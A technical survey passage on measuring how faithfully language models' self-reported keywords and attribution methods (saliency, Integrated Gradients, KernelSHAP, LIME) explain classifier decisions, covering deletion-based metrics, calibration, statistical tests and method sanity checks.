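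*Inseq* is built partly on Captum. It merges word pieces and embedding dimensions in the order the user sets, and it offers contrastive targets. The version that Sarti and colleagues describe includes the three gradient methods and LIME but not KernelSHAP; Inseq's "GradientSHAP" is a different method. The library is still in use. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) uses it to run saliency, Integrated Gradients and single-word deletion.

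*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) also scores the explanations, combining eight attribution methods with measures of faithfulness and three datasets that contain human-marked words. But its SHAP method is Partition SHAP, which estimates Shapley values differently, so its results are not direct evidence about KernelSHAP. It uses a language model to describe the attribution scores in plain English, and deliberately does not prompt that model for explanations of its own. Researchers who want to test a model's own keywords still have to write the prompts, match the answers to the text and make the keyword lists the same length themselves.

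## Scoring keyword lists by deleting and keeping words

Once the lists have the same length, researchers score each one by running the model on the text without the listed words and on those words alone.

### The measures and their directions

DeYoung and colleagues defined the two standard measures:

comprehensiveness = f(full text) − f(text without the keywords)

sufficiency gap = f(full text) − f(keywords alone)

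Here f is the target score, usually the probability of the class the model predicted for the full text. Papers generally call the second measure "sufficiency", which is confusing because a lower value is better. Two other measures use only the model's predicted class.

| Measure | What it records | More faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Fall in target score after removal of the keywords | Higher |
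| Sufficiency gap | Fall in target score when only the keywords remain | Lower |
| Flip rate | Share of texts whose decision changes after removal of the keywords | Higher |
| Smallest flipping share | Share of words that have to go, from the top of the ranking down, before the decision changes | Lower |

The last measure requires a ranking, so it suits attribution methods better than plain keyword lists. Mehrazar and colleagues also report how often the decision changes when only the keywords remain; a lower rate is better.

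Comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap can both be negative. Removing *superb* and *slow* from the film review raises its score from 0.8 to 1.0, so that pair has a comprehensiveness of −0.2. This counts against the list, because the score rose without the words that are supposed to explain it. A negative sufficiency gap counts in a list's favor, because the listed words alone score higher than the full review. For example, *superb*, *not* and *dull* alone score 1.0, so their sufficiency gap is −0.2.

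*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) specifies that the probabilities must be for the same class throughout. If a model is 90 percent sure that a review is positive and, without the keywords, 90 percent sure that it is negative, its confidence hasn't changed. But the probability of "positive" has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, so comprehensiveness is 0.8.

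### The film review scored

The full review scores 0.8, and the decision is positive above 0.3. Suppose again that the model named *superb* and *dull*.

| Two keywords | Source | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Decision flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, moving | Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP | 0.6 | 0.2 | yes |
| not, dull | Saliency, Input×Gradient | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |
| superb, dull | The model itself | 0.4 | 0.2 | no |
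| Random pair | Average of all ten pairs | 0.26 | 0.42 | 1 in 10 |

The random pairs come from the five words that affect the score. If *but* is added to those five, the averages are 0.21 and 0.48, and one of the 15 possible pairs flips the decision.

The model's own list, *superb* and *dull*, beats a random pair on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Its comprehensiveness comes entirely from *dull*, because *moving* makes up for the loss of *superb*. Its low sufficiency gap comes entirely from *superb*, because *dull* adds nothing without *not*. The pair *superb* and *moving* does at least as well as the model's list on every measure, and it is the only pair whose removal changes the decision.

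Removing words in order of their scores gives a similar result. With the rankings from Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, the decision changes after two of the five words are removed. It changes after four with Input×Gradient and after all five with saliency maps.

### When the measures disagree

With only one keyword in the list, the ranking of the methods reverses. Saliency and Input×Gradient select *not*, and removing it lowers the score by 0.4. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP select *superb* or *moving*, and removing either one does not lower the score. Removing a random word lowers it by 0.12 on average, so by this measure Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, which did best with two keywords, now do worse than chance.

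The sufficiency gap leads to the opposite conclusion about the same single words. *Superb* alone scores 0.6, a gap of 0.2, while *not* alone scores 0, a gap of 0.8. Either of two redundant pieces of evidence is enough without the other, so neither is necessary, whereas two words that work only as a pair are both necessary and not enough alone.

Shanklin and colleagues proved that such reversals can occur even if no feature counts against the decision. In their example with four features, one pair has a comprehensiveness of 0.95 and a sufficiency gap of 0.70. Another pair has 0.75 and 0.65, so it is worse on the first measure and better on the second. They argue that researchers should justify their choice of measure by how the explanation will be used. For keyword lists, the wording of the request can provide that justification. If a researcher asks for words whose removal would change the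 decision, comprehensiveness and the flip rate test whether the model gave them. The sufficiency gap is the better test if the researcher asks for words that justify the decision by themselves.

### Averaging over several lengths

Because the order of the methods can depend on the length of the list, results for one length are not enough. These are the comprehensiveness scores for the film review at three lengths:

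| Method | One word | Two words | Three words | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Saliency | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
| Random words | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

Saliency falls below random words at three keywords because its third choice, *slow*, counts against the decision, so removing it raises the score.

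Basu and Chakraborty found in real data that the ranking of two methods reversed as the lists got longer. They measured how often a list preserved more of GPT-2's original score than a random list of the same length. On German texts, when lists contained the top tenth of the tokens, gradient lists did so in 54.5 percent of comparisons and lists based on attention weights in 47.2 percent. When lists contained half the tokens, the figures were 42.0 percent for gradient lists and 66.6 percent for attention lists.

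DeYoung and colleagues averaged each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens, and called the result the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) used 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*. Longer lists generally have higher comprehensiveness, so averages over different sets of lengths are not comparable. Small percentages also mean little for short texts, since 5 percent of an 18-word review is less than one word.

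The published formula includes the case where no words are removed, for which comprehensiveness is always zero, so it divides the sum by one more than the number of lengths. For Integrated Gradients on the film review, that gives 1.6 / 4 = 0.40 instead of 0.53. The ranking of methods stays the same, but the scores do not match those from software that leaves this case out.

A model's own keyword list has only one length, unless the researcher asks for a ranking or separate lists of different lengths. An average across lengths can also hide that one method scores better on short lists and another on long ones, so a results table should give the score at each length alongside the average.

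### Reading a score

A raw score means little by itself, because deleting even randomly chosen words often lowers the target score. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, random rankings had an average sufficiency gap of 0.330 on film reviews and 0.487 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. A gap of 0.47 would therefore be worse than chance on film reviews but slightly better than chance on e-SNLI.

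High comprehensiveness can be just as misleading. Basu and Chakraborty tested 120 combinations of model, task and measure, scoring steps of reasoning instead of words. In one, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on commonsense questions, but its explanations beat random selections only 19 percent of the time. They also compared verdicts under two criteria, raw comprehensiveness above 0.5 and beating random selections more than 55 percent of the time. The verdicts differed in 44 percent of cases, and in 92 percent of those only the raw score was favorable.

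A keyword list must therefore first beat a list of random words. Basu and Chakraborty tested attribution lists by deleting words, using 56 combinations of model, English dataset and attribution method. In 18 of these combinations, the attribution lists lost to random lists more often than they won.

If the keywords do beat random words, their distance from the best attribution list shows how much they miss. One way to express this is

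share of attainable gain = (model's list − random) / (attribution list − random)

For comprehensiveness on the film review, this share is (0.4 − 0.26) / (0.6 − 0.26), or 41 percent. For the sufficiency gap, it is 100 percent because the model's list matches the one from KernelSHAP. The share becomes unstable when the attribution list scores barely higher than random words. It can also exceed 100 percent, since an attribution list is not always the best possible list. For very short texts, researchers can find the highest possible score by trying every list of the same length.

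### Scores without reliable probabilities

Commercial models often don't give researchers the class probabilities that these measures need. Researchers have three substitutes, each less informative than the one before.

Some services report the logarithm of the probability of each output token. Mehrazar and colleagues turned the log-probability of the digit that stood for the chosen emotion into a confidence between 0 and 1. The models were overconfident. On 210 texts that the researchers had set aside, GPT-4o's calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 23 percent. To calculate this error, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin.

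They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant T before softmax. They chose the T that gave the lowest calibration error on the 210 texts and applied it to the 300 test texts. For GPT-4o, the calibration error on the 210 texts fell to 6 percent.

Calibration can raise or lower comprehensiveness. Suppose deleting the keywords lowers the log-odds of the chosen class from 6 to 2. The probability falls from 0.998 to 0.881, so comprehensiveness is 0.12. With temperature T = 3, the log-odds fall from 2 to 0.67, and comprehensiveness rises to 0.22. But if deleting the keywords lowers the original log-odds from 6 to −2, the same temperature reduces comprehensiveness from 0.88 to 0.54.

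Calibration can also change how models rank. In the study by Mehrazar and colleagues, when models explained their decisions afterwards, GPT-4-turbo had the highest comprehensiveness before calibration, at 0.47 against 0.32 for GPT-4o. After calibration, GPT-4-turbo fell to 0.18 and GPT-4o to 0.27. The flip rates stayed the same, because dividing all the logits by the same number does not change the most likely answer. Comprehensiveness is therefore safer for comparing lists on one model than for comparing different models.

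Huang and colleagues had no log-probabilities from ChatGPT, so they asked it to state a confidence between 0 and 1 with its answer. These numbers were rounded and barely changed when words were deleted. For a review that called a film one of the greatest family-oriented fantasy adventures ever, deleting "greatest" lowered the confidence from 0.9 to 0.8, where it stayed even when little more than "One of the movies" was left. When ChatGPT had to explain before deciding, deleting a single word left the confidence unchanged for 82.6 percent of words. With so many ties, a good keyword list and a poor one can get the same score.

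Computing the flip rate requires only the model's answer. The measure ignores changes in the model's output that don't alter its decision, so distinguishing two keyword lists takes more texts. On the film review, the list *not*, *dull* gets the same result as the model's own list, although the two lists have different sufficiency gaps.

### The self-consistency check

Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a test for models that return only text. If a model lists certain words as necessary for a classification, it should be unable to classify the text without them. For sentiment, the check works as follows:

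1. Ask the model to classify the text as positive, negative, neutral or unknown. The prompt mentions that a redaction mark may replace some words.
2. Discard the text if the classification is wrong.
3. Ask the model for the most important words, such that without them nobody could determine the sentiment.
4. Replace every matching word in the text with the redaction mark.
5. Open a new session and classify the redacted text with the prompt from step 1.
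6. Count the list as faithful if the model can no longer classify the text.

The score is the share of texts for which the keyword list is faithful. The two classifications use the same prompt in separate sessions, so they differ only in the redacted words. Mentioning redaction in the prompt hardly affected the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2's accuracy on complete texts.

This check differs from a flip test because it includes the answer "unknown". Without *superb* and *moving*, the film review still contains *slow*, so a model might reasonably call it negative. That would flip the decision, but the model would still have classified the text instead of answering "unknown".

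Step 2 also removes wrong classifications, which users often want explained. Madsen and colleagues introduced it because wrong classifications interfere with their test of another kind of explanation, in which the model edits a text to reverse its own decision. A keyword test can compare the new answer with the model's first answer, whether or not the first answer was right, so keeping the wrong classifications seems better for keywords.

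The check doesn't limit the number of words, so a model that listed the entire text would pass. For comparison, researchers can also run steps 5 and 6 after redacting the same number of random words, and again after redacting the same number of top words from an attribution method. Doi and colleagues based their test on this check but asked for a single word, which removes the problem of length.

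A failed check is less informative than a passed one because another prompt might have produced a better list, so Madsen and colleagues tried several wordings. They still consider a failure under one natural wording a serious problem, since ordinary users will not test several.

### Telling a difference from chance

With 100 texts, the number that Huang and colleagues used, a flip rate of 30 percent has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 to 39 percent. With 300 texts the interval is 25 to 35 percent, and with 1,000 it is 27 to 33 percent. For averages such as comprehensiveness, a common interval is two standard errors on either side of the average, as in *CID* (2025), which proposes an attribution method for tabular data. Another option is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the tested texts, with repetition, and reports the range that contains 95 percent of the resulting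 averages.

One list can be better than another even when their intervals overlap. Both lists are tested on the same texts, and on some texts the model's score drops sharply whichever words are deleted. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by taking the difference between the two lists on each text. Suppose that on 100 texts the comprehensiveness of each list has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the correlation between the lists is 0.8. The margin for the difference in averages is about 0.085 if the lists are treated as separate samples and about 0.038 if they are paired, so a difference of 0.06 is convincing only in the paired analysis. *CASE* (2025) uses a paired t-test in this way to compare explanations of image classifiers.

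For flips, the corresponding method is McNemar's test, which Tropeano and colleagues used to compare the accuracy of models before and after removing some of their layers. It counts only the texts on which exactly one of the two lists flips the decision. Suppose one list flips 90 of 300 texts and the other flips 105:

- If 80 of those texts are the same, the lists differ on 35 texts, 10 against 25. Equally good lists would produce a split at least this uneven less than 2 percent of the time.
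- If only 30 are the same, the split is 60 against 75, which would happen more than 20 percent of the time.

The flip rates are 30 and 35 percent in both cases, so readers cannot tell which case applies if a paper reports only the rates.

Comparisons with random lists have their own test, one of the checks that *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes as common. Basu and Chakraborty draw random lists for each text and compute

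p = (1 + number of random lists that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random lists)

In their illustration, a list that beats 46 of 50 random lists counts as strongly faithful, but its p-value is 5/51, or 0.098, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Short texts make the problem worse. The film review has only ten pairs of words that affect the score, so a random draw matches even the best pair one time in ten. Researchers therefore need to combine results from many texts to draw a conclusion.

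Testing many texts or methods also produces false positives. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports more than 30 tests, of which two had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce. Comparing four methods on three datasets with three measures already takes 36 tests. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most αk/m, where α is the tolerated share of false discoveries. Only the results with the k smallest p-values count as significant.

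The correction can be too strict with few random lists. For BERT, Basu and Chakraborty usually tested 500 texts, with 100 random lists per text and α = 0.10. The smallest possible p-value was 1/101, so with 500 texts, none could be significant after correction unless at least 50 were. The share of significant texts was zero in 17 of their 20 combinations of method and dataset, and at least 11 percent in the other three. Those zeros are therefore weak evidence against the keyword lists. More random lists per text, or a single test across all the texts, would avoid the problem.

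A model may also answer differently each time, so Herrewijnen and colleagues advise against treating a single run as definitive. Huang and colleagues avoided most of this variation by always taking the model's most likely next word. Where that is impossible, running the unedited text twice shows how often the decision changes without any deletion. The flip rate after deletion has to be well above that rate to suggest that the deleted words affected the decision. KernelSHAP's random masks add more variation, so Tropeano and colleagues averaged their results over three random seeds.

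## How the deletion test can mislead, and the repairs

A model's score can fall after a deletion even if the deleted words hardly mattered, possibly because the shortened text is an off-distribution input, one unlike anything in the training data. For example, a model trained on complete reviews may classify "…, …, not dull but slow" as negative because the praise is missing or because the text is unlike a complete review.

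Suppose the film review model also lowered its score by 0.1 for every gap. Each pair of keywords would gain 0.2 in comprehensiveness, so the ranking of the pairs would stay the same. But the flip rate would rise, with six of the ten pairs overturning the decision instead of one. For example, deleting *not* and *dull*, which used to leave the review positive at 0.4, would leave it at 0.2 and overturn the decision. The sufficiency gap would get worse, because keeping only two of the review's six words leaves four gaps, which lowers the score by 0.4 for every list.

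In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) point out that, for a single trained model, removing the words is clearly what lowered the score. They object that the model's score for text with missing words depends on factors other than what it learned from data, such as its random starting weights. They give the example of a model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word leaves only the mask token, which never appeared in training, so every explanation compares a real word's score with the same arbitrary number.

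Hase and colleagues removed random words from texts in SNLI, a dataset of the same kind as e-SNLI. BERT models whose training included texts with such gaps lost up to 22.9 percentage points less accuracy than ordinary ones. Much of the ordinary models' loss therefore came from the gaps themselves, since the remaining words still held enough evidence for a model used to gaps to classify the texts.

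### Retraining after each deletion

ROAR (remove and retrain), which Hooker and colleagues proposed for image classifiers in 2019, avoids the problem by training new models. Applied to text, it deletes an attribution method's top words from all the training and test texts, trains a new model on what remains, and measures its accuracy. If accuracy falls more than it does after random deletions, the attribution method's top words carry information about the label.

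However, the new model can make up for the missing words. If a method finds only *superb*, the new model can learn to rely on *moving*, so its accuracy stays high. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) describes a recursive version of ROAR for text that addresses this. Recursive ROAR deletes words in small steps, training a new model and recomputing the attributions after each one. Once *superb* is deleted, for example, Integrated Gradients gives *moving* the full 0.6 instead of 0.3.

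The gaps can also reveal the label. Suppose a method deletes praise from positive reviews and criticism from negative ones, and praise usually comes first. The new model can then learn that an early gap means a positive review. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) cite this leak in *F-Fidelity* as a reason to avoid ROAR. Like the redundant words, the leak keeps accuracy high and makes good attribution methods look worse than they are.

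Retraining also takes a lot of compute. Recursive ROAR in steps of 10 percent needs about ten trained models for each attribution method. None of them is the model whose decision the researchers wanted to explain. Testing a chat model's own keywords this way would also require a keyword list for every training text.

### Training one model to accept gaps

Hase and colleagues train a single model on both complete and incomplete texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of its tokens. Because the gaps are random, they cannot reveal the label. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

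Madsen and colleagues train models with half of each batch intact and anywhere from none to all of the tokens masked in the other half. On 16 datasets, this did not lower the accuracy of RoBERTa models on complete texts, though training took roughly twice as long. They also checked whether masked texts had become normal for the model. When every token was masked, ordinary models did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models trained with masking did about as well as that guess. A statistical test on the models' internal activations found that masked texts were consistently within the familiar range only after training with masking. Such a test can give a clear warning that a text is out-of-distribution, but it cannot prove that a text is in-distribution.

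Unlike ROAR, both approaches test the model they explain. This helps a developer who trains a classifier this way from the start and then deploys it. But an outside researcher who retrains an existing classifier gets a second model, which may base its decisions on different things. The method of Madsen and colleagues also relies on a mask token, which most chat models lack. They suggest that a notice in the prompt about redaction, as in their self-consistency check, may be enough for these models.

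F-Fidelity uses one copy of the model for all attribution methods. Researchers train the copy further on texts with random words missing, up to a fixed share of each text. They then delete random subsets of each list's keywords from the texts, never exceeding that share, and record how much the copy's accuracy falls. This takes far less compute than ROAR, but it tests the keywords on the copy instead of the original model they explain.

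To find out whether the extra training was worthwhile, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to attributions from established methods, so they knew the correct ranking. On images, plain deletion sometimes ranked the noisier attributions higher. On two text datasets, using Integrated Gradients attributions for a recurrent network, plain deletion and F-Fidelity both recovered the ranking almost perfectly. Zheng and colleagues recommend plain deletion when a model's accuracy holds up well under random masking.

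Gaps can change every list's score without changing the ranking, as in the film review, so this result need not conflict with the large effects that Hase and colleagues found on text. The noise levels were also far apart, which made them easier to rank than two good keyword lists. Gaps also affect methods differently. On SNLI, training with gaps lowered LIME's comprehensiveness from 82 to 75 points and raised that of Integrated Gradients from 34 to 43, shrinking LIME's lead from 48 points to 32. Without such training, the ranking of equally long lists is therefore more trustworthy than their raw scores, and large differences are more trustworthy than small ones.

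### Lists chosen by deletion

KernelSHAP and single-word deletion have an advantage on deletion tests because they choose words by masking them. Hase and colleagues went further and searched directly for the word list with the best test score. Their parallel local search starts with ten random lists, makes a small change to each, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats. A simpler random search tries many random lists and keeps the best. Hase and colleagues allowed each method the same number of passes through the model, typically 1,000 per explanation.

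These are the results for ordinary BERT models on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage, in percentage points of probability:

| Method | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel local search | 72.8 | −1.2 |
| Random search | 55.8 | −0.6 |
| LIME | 52.0 | 2.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 16.8 | 20.8 |

Across the datasets, the local search beat the second-best method by up to 17 points on comprehensiveness and 5.4 points on sufficiency. Even random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. The study did not include KernelSHAP, but LIME is closely related to it.

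Attribution lists can therefore score far below the best possible list. Keywords with a comprehensiveness of 52 on BoolQ would match LIME and look nearly perfect, but they would score 21 points below a list that the search found. Even that list may not be the best, since Hase and colleagues could try every possible list only for texts of about ten tokens or fewer.

How far attribution lists fall short of the best deletion order depends on the data. Madsen and colleagues compared three methods on models trained to accept masks. They scored each method by the area between its accuracy curve and the curve for random masking, where larger areas are better. On one dataset, a search for the best deletion order scored 56.4, single-word deletion 51.6 and Integrated Gradients 31.8. On another, all three scored between 40 and 41.

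A list with the best possible test score is not necessarily the best explanation. In a dataset of questions about medical trials, the local search found words that alone made ordinary models about 21 points more confident than the full text did. This extra confidence improves the list's score on the sufficiency gap, although it may partly reflect an odd reaction to fragments. Hase and colleagues also searched separately for each measure, so a single list may not reach both scores in the table. They recommend using searched lists as explanations only for models trained on text with gaps. For ordinary models, such lists are more useful for showing how much higher a keyword list could score.

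KernelSHAP has an advantage on deletion tests because both use masking. If a model's own keywords do worse than KernelSHAP, this advantage may explain part of the difference. If they do better, and KernelSHAP had enough samples, the result is stronger evidence for the keywords than a win over a saliency map.

### Scores that keep more words

Some tests use the attribution scores themselves instead of a list of top words. In the soft measures that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, a word's score between 0 and 1 is its chance of staying in the text. A word with a score of 0.9 stays in nine of ten random versions. If D is the distance between the model's output probabilities for the full text and an altered one, then

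soft sufficiency = 1 − D(words kept by score) / D(all words masked)

soft comprehensiveness = D(words removed by score) / D(all words masked)

with negative sufficiency values set to zero. Higher is better for both measures. Zhao and Shan hoped that soft masking would reduce the problem of strange inputs, but it creates a new one: a method with higher scores overall keeps more words, so the model has more of the text to work with.

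*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) shows how badly this can distort a comparison. On long film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens, while Integrated Gradients kept 18. The random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, ahead of Integrated Gradients at 0.089, saliency at 0.087 and Input×Gradient at 0.086.

The correction raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.09 keep an average of 1.64 words out of four. With α = 0.5, they become 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, which raises the average to 2.4 words without changing how the words rank. The study repeats this for shares from 5 to 95 percent and reports the area under the resulting curve.

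On the same film reviews, the correction moved random scores from second place to last in the sufficiency ranking. Attention weights and Value Zeroing, which blanks one token at a time inside the model, rose from the bottom two places to the top two. They had ranked low largely because attention weights kept only 17 tokens and Value Zeroing only 8.

The same study proposes Grad-ELLM, an attribution method that combines attention with gradients. It had the best average comprehensiveness on both smaller models tested, and no method clearly led on sufficiency. However, for each model and dataset, the study used the number of model layers that gave Grad-ELLM the best scores on these measures, which gave it an advantage over the other methods.

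Even after the correction, established methods did not always beat chance. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, average soft comprehensiveness was 0.366 for Integrated Gradients, 0.372 for Input×Gradient and 0.377 for random scores.

The correction cannot help with a model's own keywords if they come without scores, because listed words would score 1 and all others 0, and raising 1 or 0 to a positive power leaves it unchanged. Giving every list the same number of words serves the same purpose as the correction.

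### What fills the gaps

The best way to remove a word depends on the model. For ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, Hase and colleagues recommend using the mask token or blocking the model's attention to the removed words. On short film reviews, replacing words with zero vectors lowered BERT's accuracy by up to 10 points more than using the mask token did. GPT-2 has no mask token, and Basu and Chakraborty found that substitutes for it worked badly. In their tests, attention lists beat random lists 60 percent of the time when they deleted the other words, but only 13 percent of the time when they masked them.

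Their framework, ICE, therefore removes words in two ways. It either deletes them or uses retrieval infill, which replaces them with passages from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out words that name the label. ICE treats its random lists the same way as the list under test, which cancels any effect of the gaps that all lists share.

The choice of replacement can still decide which method scores higher. On e-SNLI with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, attention lists beat random lists 86 percent of the time under deletion, and gradient lists beat them 84 percent of the time. With infill, the result for attention fell to 43 percent, while the result for gradients barely changed, at 83 percent. On long film reviews, infill instead raised the result for attention from 71 to 92 percent, probably because deleting most of a long review leaves a very unnatural text. Such large differences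 between deletion and infill were unusual, and the median for attention lists on short texts was 1.7 points.

Infill can mislead too, because the new words can carry meaning. Replacing *not* with "very" in the film review would turn praise into criticism. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating any difference as uncertainty about the list. That seems sensible, though agreement between two replacements does not rule out a shared fault. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. With GPT-2 on short film reviews, win rates for attention lists ranged from 43 to 73 percent across five prompts.

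Basu and Chakraborty also compared faithfulness with human judgment. For three models on e-SNLI, they found almost no correlation (absolute value below 0.04) between how often a list beat random lists and how well it matched the words people had marked. They conclude that faithfulness is unrelated to plausibility, meaning agreement with annotators, but one dataset can't support so general a claim. Their win rates are also noisy because they used 50 random lists per text, and noise weakens any correlation. Their main experiments covered only attention and gradients, so they provide no direct evidence about KernelSHAP.

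### Measures that test different claims

Fixing all these problems would not make the measures agree. Shanklin and colleagues compare comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap with a third measure, infidelity, which checks the attribution scores directly. For each change to the input, it adds up the scores of the affected words and compares the sum with the actual fall in the target score:

infidelity = average of (predicted fall − actual fall)²

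A lower score is better. If each change masks a single word of the film review, the actual falls are 0 for *superb* and *moving*, 0.4 for *not* and *dull*, and −0.2 for *slow*.

| Method | Infidelity | Comprehensiveness, two words | Sufficiency gap, two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.032 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.052 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.054 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Saliency | 0.064 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

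Input×Gradient does best on infidelity and ties for last on the other two measures. The choice of changes also favors certain methods. Single-word deletion would have an infidelity of zero here, because its scores are the actual falls. If the changes instead masked groups of words, weighted as in KernelSHAP's regression, KernelSHAP's scores would have the lowest infidelity of any that add up to 0.8.

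Shanklin and colleagues also scored their four-feature example on infidelity, and the explanation that did best was the worst on both other measures. They argue that such conflicts arise because the measures test different claims, not because of measurement error. For example, one measure may test whether the listed words are necessary for the decision, and another whether they are enough to produce it. Averaging the measures would therefore hide the disagreement without resolving it.

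They advise justifying the choice by how the explanation will be used, and stating which claim the explanation makes, which altered inputs bear on that claim and how to combine the results. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which must give the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by Shapley values, with an approved applicant as the reference input. Shanklin and colleagues favor a reference close to the approval threshold, because the notice should show where the application fell short.

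Deciding how to treat reasons that work together is harder. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each half 2, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either half of the combination would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed problems. Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would work here, but not in general, because it misses redundant problems, just as single-word deletion misses *superb* and *moving*.

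Single-word deletion is therefore the better comparison method for finding the one keyword whose removal would lower the score most. KernelSHAP is better for finding which words together produced the score.

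## Checking and ranking the four methods themselves

Beating a comparison method is evidence of faithfulness only if that method describes the model reasonably well. Researchers check the methods by randomizing the model's weights, by retraining the model, and by adding a known reason for its predictions to the training data.

### Scrambling and retraining the model

An attribution should depend on what the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checking how the attributions changed. Plain gradients changed, as they should. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, kept outlining the objects in the picture even after many of the weights were random. Input×Gradient and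 Integrated Gradients also kept some of the outline, because both multiply by the picture itself. On text, the same multiplication could favor words with long embedding vectors regardless of what the later layers do.

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) applied the idea to four BERT-family classifiers on four datasets and added a retraining test. It compared each trained model with a retrained model, which started from different random weights in the layers above the pretrained encoder, and with an untrained model, which kept the encoder but had random weights in those layers. For each text, it listed the top quarter of the tokens for each model and measured the overlap between two lists as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. Two random lists would overlap by about 14 percent.

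| Method | Overlap with retrained model | Overlap with untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 68% | 69% |
| Integrated Gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

Only KernelSHAP clearly separated trained models from untrained ones. Its overlap with the retrained model was more than ten points higher than with the untrained model in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. For saliency, the overlap was almost the same whether or not the upper layers had been trained. However, the trained and untrained models shared an encoder, and every gradient passes through it to reach the embeddings. The saliency lists may therefore reflect what the encoder learned, and randomizing the encoder too might have changed them much more.

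The imperfect overlap between the top keywords of trained and retrained models is weaker evidence against the methods. The paper treats the two models as almost functionally equivalent because they made the same prediction on 88 to 98 percent of texts, but models can make the same prediction for different reasons. Suppose one training run produces a film review model that relies on *superb* and another produces one that relies on *moving*. Both models classify a review containing both words as positive. Their top keywords differ, but both lists are correct. Implementation invariance does not apply to such models because they give different outputs for some other texts.

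KernelSHAP also explained the untrained models well. On short film reviews with BERT, deleting tokens in the order KernelSHAP ranked them changed the untrained model's decision after 26 percent of the tokens, compared with 49 percent for a random order. A model with random upper layers still computes something that an attribution can describe, so this result isn't a defect in KernelSHAP. But a good deletion score doesn't show that the model learned anything sensible.

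### Planting the answer

Scrambling can expose a method that ignores the model, but it cannot show that a method finds the right words. For that, researchers need a decision whose reason they already know. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* created such decisions as follows:

1. Copy some real texts, insert artificial tokens, and let those tokens determine the label. Adding the copies made each dataset 20 percent larger.
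2. Train one model on the enlarged dataset and another on the original.
3. Test both on new texts whose labels depend only on the planted tokens. The first model was right at least 99.7 percent of the time, and the second only 50 percent, so nothing else in those texts gave the label away.
4. Compute attributions for the first model, and record what share of the planted tokens reaches the top of the list. If there are two planted tokens, only the top two places count.

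The simplest shortcut was a single token that determined the label. In a second version, the token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In a third, the order of two tokens determined the label. For the two-token shortcuts, some ordinary texts contained just one of the tokens and kept their original label, so the model had to learn the combination.

These are the average shares of planted tokens found, over three datasets and three kinds of shortcut. The LSTM is an older recurrent network.

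| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency (vector length) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero reference | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask or unknown-word reference | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Saliency was almost perfect on BERT but the worst method on the LSTM, where it typically found only one of two planted tokens. The paper suggests that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy. Integrated Gradients from a zero reference scored exactly the same as Input×Gradient in all nine BERT tests, so averaging gradients along the path from zero to the input didn't improve the results. This is possibly because BERT rescales embeddings to a standard size before using them, so halving an embedding barely changes its effect.

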